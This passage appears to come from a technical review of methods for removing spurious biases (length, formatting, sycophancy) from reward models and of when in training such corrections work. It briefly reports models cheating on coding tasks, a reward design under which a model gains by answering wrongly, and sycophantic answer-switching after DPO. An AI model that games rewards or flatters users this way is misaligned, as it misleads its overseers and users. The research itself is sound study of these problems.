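The autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, so the researchers used only those layers. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, including one that responded to the asterisks Markdown uses for bold text.

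The SteerRM paper tests six reward models on RM-Bench and compares SteerRM with a cruder correction, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations at each chosen layer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

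By the rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, SteerRM removed about a third of the effect of style while reducing the effect of correctness only slightly. It could not remove some of the remaining style effect, because a third of the Hard comparisons compare a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one, both in plain text, so Markdown plays no role. Patterning removed more of the style effect but reduced the effect of correctness far more.

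Sun and colleagues found that subtraction reduced overall accuracy to near chance, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The comparison supports this conclusion less strongly than they suggest, because subtraction shifts every answer by the same amount, including plain-text answers with no formatting to remove, and they applied it at several layers. Projection removes only as much of a direction as an answer contains. Fein and colleagues' success with length bias shows that a correction can work without an autoencoder, at least for some biases.

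SteerRM's formatting features transferred between models better than its accuracy results did. When features selected on a Skywork model were suppressed in a reward model from the Tulu 3 project, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent and Normal accuracy from 73.8 to 63.4 percent. Suppressing features selected on the Tulu model itself hardly changed Normal accuracy. The two models represented formatting similarly but evidently used it differently.

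SteerRM also raised a Gemma 2 2B reward model's Hard accuracy from 39.1 to 44.8 percent. In a small test of another cue, adding polite phrases to the worse answers reduced a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0 percent.

### When a correction works on test data but fails under selection

RM-Bench tests reward models on answers that researchers collected in advance. Best-of-N selection picks the answer the reward model scores highest, so the selected answers differ systematically from a pre-collected set. Among 64 answers to one prompt, the highest reward is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If reward and length are both roughly normal and have a correlation of 0.10, the selected answer will be about 0.23 standard deviations longer than average (0.10 × 2.3).

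Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter here, and a correction based on all answers pooled together can get these wrong. Consider four answers with invented rewards:

| | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100 words, reward 1.0 | 200 words, reward 0.0 |
| Prompt B | 300 words, reward 1.5 | 400 words, reward 0.5 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is exactly zero. Yet selection picks the shorter answer for both prompts.

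Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across the same five reward models. Within prompts, however, all four recent models ended up favoring shorter answers rather than longer ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, the same correction left all four favoring longer answers more strongly than before, and one reward model's best-of-64 accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

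Projection did better when the reward models were used to select answers. Fein and colleagues estimated a new length direction from some AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on others. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected answers won more length-adjusted comparisons for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

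Measuring within prompts still doesn't show how a policy will respond. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a reward that adds up length, confidence and correctness, of which only correctness has real value. Suppose the three features have equal variance in the starting policy's answers, and length and correctness have a correlation of $\rho$. Removing length from the reward then changes the optimized policy's average correctness by

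$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

The correction helps if the policy's long answers tend to be wrong, which makes $\rho$ negative. It hurts if they tend to be right, because rewarding length was then indirectly rewarding correctness. The reward model, the correction and the test data are identical in both cases, so a score computed from those data alone can't show whether the correction will help or hurt.

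The same formula applies to confidence. Hedging takes words, so longer answers may be less confident. If so, correcting for length would make the policy more confident. This fits the experiment in which a length penalty made a Llama policy overconfident. At the strongest penalty, its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

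Ranking tests also do not detect changes in reward scale. When Fein and colleagues removed the position direction from Skywork Qwen 8B, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, but the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 10.7 to 6.9. A policy trained on the corrected rewards at the same $\beta$ would respond roughly as if $\beta$ had risen by half. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of rewards before and after a correction. They also advise testing the correction on at least two starting policies while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy.

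### Why further training brings a removed feature back

A developer may later update a corrected reward model with new preference data. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analyze what happens if the projection stays in place while the layers below it continue to train. They use a two-layer linear network with squared loss, not a reward model. Let $W_s$ be the encoder weights for the spurious feature $x_s$, $w$ the head's weights, $P$ the projection and $\delta$ the prediction error. The encoder weights then change at the rate

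$$\frac{dW_s}{dt} = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_s]$$

Before the removal, the trained network's errors were uncorrelated with $x_s$. Removing the feature takes its contribution out of the predictions, so the errors then correlate with it. Further gradient descent reduces these errors by encoding $x_s$ again, along a direction that the head already uses to read core features. The old encoding receives no gradient and does not change. Removing the feature more cleanly does not prevent the network from relearning it, because the rate of relearning depends on the error that the removal causes.

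The recovery can have two phases if the spurious feature correlates with a core one. In a simplified version with correlation $\rho$, the share of the original reliance that has returned by time $t$ is

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(e^{-(1+\rho)t}+e^{-(1-\rho)t}\right)$$

in suitable units of time. The table uses a correlation of 0.9.

| Time | Reliance restored | Added loss still remaining |
|---|---|---|
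| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 55% | 4% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 98% | below 0.1% |

In the fast phase, the network recovers nearly all the lost performance by putting more weight on the core feature as a substitute and regaining some reliance on the spurious one. In the slow phase, it shifts weight from the core feature back to the spurious one, which improves performance very little further. Stopping between the phases keeps about half of the correction.

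Early stopping is less useful when the correlation between the features is lower. At a correlation of 0.5, the best stopping point leaves 62 percent of the reliance restored and 11 percent of the added loss. If the features are unrelated, the core feature cannot substitute for the spurious one, and there is only one phase. In this model, the share of reliance restored at any time does not depend on how strongly the spurious feature predicts the label, so a weak spurious feature returns to its old strength as quickly as a strong one.

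For a reward model, this suggests that an update on preference data with the usual bias toward longer answers would gradually undo a length correction. The model relearns the feature only when its error correlates with length, so data in which length adds no information should not undo the correction. Freezing the layers below the projection would also prevent relearning, but then the update could change only the head. In either case, the developer would have to measure reliance on length again with edited answers or conflict pairs, because the original direction may no longer capture the feature.

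Repeating the projection soon after an update can lower accuracy, because the rebuilt spurious feature initially shares its direction with core features. Fel and colleagues showed this in a small nonlinear network by re-estimating and removing the direction at regular intervals. When the interval was 20 steps or more, each new removal cut accuracy to about 50 percent, although the network could have reached 65 percent without the spurious feature. After a long run with a fixed projection, the directions had separated, and a new removal reduced accuracy little more than losing the spurious feature would by itself.

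Removing the direction every 10 steps or fewer also failed, because the network learned to encode the spurious feature in combination with core features, where a linear probe could not detect it. The network still used the feature, and its accuracy stayed at 80 percent after another removal.

Penalizing reliance on a feature throughout the update may work better than removing the feature beforehand. Fel and colleagues tried this on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model that DPO training makes more likely to abandon its answers under pressure from the user. A language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1 percent of the preference pairs, and filtering the pairs helped little. Penalizing the preference margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its starting level and preserved nearly all the gains on other benchmarks. The original direction became slightly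 worse at detecting sycophancy during training, but a newly fitted linear probe still detected it perfectly.

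## Experiments that vary when the correction is made

An early correction may outperform a late one because of the method rather than the timing, since developers use different methods at different stages. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment must apply the same correction at several points in training. No published experiment appears to have done this with a reward model trained on preference pairs. The closest evidence comes from experiments on a video-language model, text and image classifiers, and the pretraining of a language model, in which starting early did not consistently work better.

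### A video-language model that stopped watching

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about videos. A rule checked the answers, so there was no reward model. A right answer earned 0.9 and correct formatting another 0.1. The model could often earn the full reward without following the video, for example by guessing from the wording of the question. Xu calls this a visual shortcut.

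Xu measured it by shuffling the frames of each test video and recording the share of answers that stayed the same. The 640 multiple-choice questions were about the order of events and came from a different source than the training data. A model that relied on the order should often change its answer, giving a low score. Each question had five options, so random guessing on the shuffled videos would give a score of about 0.2.

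In ordinary training, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to about 0.91 by about step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Because the score started high, "onset" here means when use of the shortcut increases sharply, not when it first appears.

The correction was a penalty of $\lambda$ for each correct answer that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. Xu trained three checkpoints from the ordinary run for 50 more steps at $\lambda = 1$, with one run per checkpoint.

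| Penalty begins | Score at that point | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 0.75 to 0.78 | Fell to 0.60 |
| During onset | Rising from 0.78 to 0.91 | Fell to between 0.74 and 0.78 |
| After consolidation | About 0.91 | Stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 |

Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention. Part of the final gap existed at the start, when the late run was about 0.15 higher than the early one. If both runs had been approaching the same level, each at a speed proportional to its remaining distance, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew to between 0.18 and 0.28. This suggests that the consolidated shortcut was harder to remove, though the evidence is weak because there was only one run per starting point.

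Another of Xu's runs weakens the case for a critical window. It applied the same penalty from the first step and continued for 150 steps. The score still climbed to about 0.89, then fell to 0.67, below its starting value. So the penalty did not prevent the shortcut from forming, but later reversed it. The late run may have needed more than 50 steps.

It is also odd that starting the correction at step 0 led to a peak of 0.89 and a final level of 0.67, while starting slightly later, but still before onset, gave 0.60. Repeated runs would show whether the difference is due to chance.

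### What the penalty rewarded

Xu also tried a penalty of 2 from the first step, which lowered the score to 0.48. The table shows how accuracy changed on the same test. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Penalty | Shortcut score | Right answers | Right and unchanged by shuffling | Right and changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 61% | 47% | 14% |
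| 2 | 0.48 | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Xu interprets the result to mean that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and the penalty removed the inflated part. The last column partly supports this, because right answers that depended on the order of events rose by 13 points as a share of all answers. But right answers that survived shuffling fell by 40 points, and the other 27 points became wrong answers.

The reward may explain this. At $\lambda = 1$, a right answer earned nothing if the model also gave it after shuffling, while a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1. The model could therefore gain reward by getting such questions wrong, so a lower shortcut score does not necessarily mean that it relied more on the video.

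The training algorithm may also explain why the late penalty had so little effect. Xu used a version of GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Once the shortcut has consolidated, every answer in a group may be right and unchanged. All of them would then earn zero, so none would beat the average and the penalty would give the model nothing to learn from.

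In preference training, unlike in the training of Xu's video model, pairs whose preferred response is shorter counteract the length bias more strongly as it grows. A reward model therefore does not necessarily become as resistant to correction as the video model did.

### Later starts in text classifiers and pretraining

*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found a small advantage for starting the correction late. The researchers trained BERT on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. They first trained an ordinary model and took very high confidence on an example as a sign of shortcuts. They then softened the labels of the examples on which that model was very confident. For instance, if its confidence was 0.99, the labelled class received a target of 0.56 and an extra dummy class received the other 0.44.

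They trained the corrected model for five epochs and varied when it used the soft labels. They tested on the ordinary FEVER test set and on two sets of rewritten claims in which surface cues are unreliable.

| Soft labels used in | FEVER | Rewritten claims, set 1 | Rewritten claims, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No epochs | 85.6% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| All five epochs | 86.6% | 57.7% | 63.9% |
| First three epochs | 87.1% | 57.8% | 64.4% |
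| Last three epochs | 87.5% | 60.3% | 66.9% |

The last two rows are a fair test of timing because both models had three epochs of soft labels. The later schedule was 2.5 points better on both sets of rewritten claims, even though the learning rate was falling toward zero by then. He and colleagues think soft labels slow useful learning at the start. Another possibility is that the model with early soft labels relearned the shortcut in its last two epochs, when it trained on ordinary labels.

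The advantage could also be noise. The paper gives a single figure for each schedule, and the two sets have only 717 and 712 claims, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The experiment is weak evidence that correcting later works better, and it does not support the idea that a correction must begin in the first epoch.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the correction began on a much larger scale. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on 600 billion tokens. The correction consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals, and in some versions a special tag marking harmful content. It began at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of pretraining, after 60 percent, or never. Before it began, the models trained only on safe text.

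Models were judged safer if harmful requests succeeded less often. With ordinary sampling, starting the correction after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining usually gave the safest models, and after further training on math problems, starting after 20 percent was best. With a decoding method that used the tag to discard unsafe continuations, starting at the beginning was best. The results for ordinary sampling were averaged over five sets of sampled answers, which shows how much results vary between samples but not between pretraining runs.

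Models that started later also saw less corrective data, but this cannot explain why a middle start produced a safer model than an immediate one, since the immediate start saw the most. Sam and colleagues found that earlier starts made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the models' activations. A correction can evidently improve what a model encodes without improving its behavior to the same degree.

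This experiment is less relevant to reward models than it may seem. Training on safe text delays learning about harmful content but does not teach the model a harmful habit. But a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs before the correction may be learning to reward length throughout that period.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is better evidence for acting early, although the early and late corrections it compares are different. Its models could cheat on a task instead of solving it. Removing all examples of cheating before supervised fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Penalties during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating, including on other coding tests. Larger penalties cut the rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one of these tests and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. However, filtering works only if a developer can recognize the bad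 examples and do without them. This is difficult when the spurious feature is length, because a preference pair in which the longer answer wins is often correctly labelled.

### An early benefit that later training erased

An early correction may also fail to last. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often it matched the object's class. They trained networks on these images, then fine-tuned them on images in which the texture was a strong shortcut. Each test image had a texture from the wrong class. The figures are averages over a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, with three random seeds each.

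| Texture matches class in first stage | Followed the object: before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs | Followed the texture: before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |

Making the texture uninformative at first clearly helped, but one epoch of fine-tuning removed most of the benefit, and 48 epochs removed all of it. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images while the texture still predicted the class did not help even before fine-tuning, so the benefit depended on the texture's relation to the label.

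More of the benefit remained in an easier experiment on handwritten digits. After one epoch of fine-tuning, a small convolutional network classified 63.3 percent of conflicting digits correctly if the texture had matched the label 25 percent of the time in the first stage, and 12.5 percent if it had matched 75 percent of the time. A small attention-based network classified 95.4 percent correctly if the texture had matched 25 percent of the time, and 48.0 percent if it had always matched.

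Preference data would probably erase an early correction more slowly, because they contain many conflict pairs. But they should still weaken it as long as length helps the model predict labels, much as further training can restore a feature that a developer has projected out. A correction to the data therefore has to continue for as long as the model trains on biased data.

### Critical learning periods

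The idea that early training can have permanent effects comes largely from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* by Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017). They trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then on sharp ones for 160 epochs. If the blurred stage lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp images, and its error could be up to three times as high. When they limited the blur to 40 epochs and varied when it began, it did the most damage early in training and little or none later. The term "critical period" comes from animal development. For example, kittens deprived of sight in one eye early in life can suffer lasting damage to their vision.

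Networks recovered quickly, however, when the images in the first stage were upside down or the class labels were randomly permuted. Even replacing the images with noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

A misleading cue in preference data seems more like permuted labels than blur, so it is less likely to cause permanent damage. It changes what the model learns to reward, but the text still contains everything needed to judge correctness, and the base model has already learned to process that text.

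Competition between features could still have a lasting effect. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) studied networks with two equally informative inputs. Blurring one input early in training left the network unable to combine the two properly later, even after many clean examples. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar competition in linear networks, and the effect was stronger in deeper ones. The same mechanism might apply if a reward model learns to use length before correctness early in preference training, though neither study included a misleading cue.

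Timing also matters more for some corrections than for others. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. They trained ResNet-18 and another image classifier for about 200 epochs, with five runs per setting. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 rather than at the start raised ResNet-18's test error from about 5 to 7 percent. Stopping it after 100 epochs made no difference.

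Data augmentation was much less sensitive to timing: 50 epochs of it had roughly the same effect whenever they occurred. Tied pairs and edited answers are also changes to the data, so a late start might weaken them less than it would weaken a penalty on the weights. This is only an analogy, since augmentation in these experiments was not meant to remove a shortcut.

### Equal steps with unequal learning rates

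Later experiments suggest that much of the apparent permanence comes from the learning rate. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3 percent per epoch. A network trained on blurred images for 60 epochs started its 160 epochs of sharp images at a learning rate of 0.016, and one trained on blurred images for 140 epochs started them at 0.0014. Without the blurred stage, a network would have started them at 0.1.

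Resetting the learning rate to 0.1 when training switched to sharp images almost closed the gap in accuracy. In a related experiment that began with a small subset of the images instead of blurred ones, the reset closed the gap completely. The damage was harder to undo when only some classes had been blurred. The network continued to confuse those classes with others, a problem largely invisible in its overall accuracy. A spurious feature could also leave errors limited to a small part of the data.

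Achille and colleagues had found critical periods even with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate cannot be the whole explanation. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer another part of it. In a network whose output does not change when all its weights are multiplied by the same number, the learning rate matters only relative to the size of the weights. The effective learning rate is

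$$\frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

for gradient descent, where $\eta$ is the nominal rate and $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. For Adam it falls to a half. Real networks have this property only approximately, but larger weights still tend to make them less responsive to updates.

Lyle and colleagues kept the weights at a fixed size and periodically raised the learning rate. This helped networks replace features they had learned from early data, in image classification with a growing dataset and in reinforcement learning. Each increase had to be temporary because the network needs a low rate to make fine adjustments afterward.

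The same problem can arise in a reward model. If its learning rate falls linearly to zero, a correction that starts halfway through gets half the steps but only a quarter of the learning rate summed over training. A late correction could therefore do worse even if the model's reliance on length were no harder to change later in training. Xu matched the number of steps in the video experiment but does not report whether the learning rates also matched.

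Qiu and colleagues found that the more strongly a cue correlated with the label, the harder it was for gradient descent to repurpose the neurons that had learned the cue. Reversal should therefore also be easier for cues that correlate weakly with the label, such as length and lists.

### A late correction to reward models

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, come closest to a timing experiment on reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B for one epoch on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. The 938 training steps had three stages:

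1. For 480 steps, the reward model trained normally and acquired a length bias.
2. For 240 steps, a tiny separate network learned to predict the model's reward from the length of the response alone.
3. For the last 218 steps, the two networks took turns training. The reward model's loss now included a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the tiny network's predictions.

The reward model therefore received only about 109 updates with the penalty, all in the last quarter of the run. The table shows its accuracy separately for test pairs where the chosen answer was longer and those where it was shorter.

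| Reward model | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Corrected late | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 24 to 8 points for Qwen and from 33 to 3 points for Gemma, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that a reward model's reliance on length is still reversible after half an epoch of ordinary training. It does not show that a much later correction would have worked equally well, or that an earlier one would have worked less well.

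Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of the Qwen model with all the parts learning together from the start. They used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer to a fixed reference answer, after adjusting for length. The staged version won 72.6 percent of the time, the joint version 71.5 percent, and the ordinary reward model about 69 percent.

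The small advantage of the staged version might be unrelated to timing. In joint training, the penalty begins before the tiny network has learned the length bias, so the early correction is also less accurate. The paper reports one result for each version, and starting the penalty earlier gave no visible benefit. Isolating the effect of timing would require an equally accurate length curve in both versions.

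### Whether a stronger correction can make up for a late start

For a model with fixed features, a late correction can match an early one. In the mean-bias example used earlier for tied pairs, the length weight $w$ then follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 0.05 - \frac{k\,w}{4}$$

where $k$ is 1 without tied pairs and rises as a developer adds them. With $k = 4$, the weight settles at 0.05 whether it starts at 0 or at its uncorrected value of 0.2. After 3 units of time, the early correction has let it rise to 0.048, and the late one has brought it down to 0.057. With $k = 8$, the late correction reaches 0.048 after only about 1 unit. A late start is a delay here, and a stronger correction shortens it.

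A real reward model can also change its features, so an early bias might affect what it learns next. A developer who starts correcting late can compensate with a stronger correction, but only until it makes the model worse at judging quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied the weight of a term that penalizes length bias during reward model training. With a very small weight, the bias remained. With a weight of 1, it fell substantially and accuracy on RewardBench peaked. A much larger weight reduced the bias the most, but accuracy dropped sharply.

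None of the experiments tested how far that compensation can go. Xu tried the stronger penalty only from the beginning of training, and Zhao and colleagues used one strength throughout. To settle the question, researchers would have to start the same correction from several reward model checkpoints, at several strengths, and train each run at the same learning rate until the model's reliance on length stopped changing. Some of the checkpoints would have to be very early, because the differences Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma reward models were already largest after 1,000 steps.
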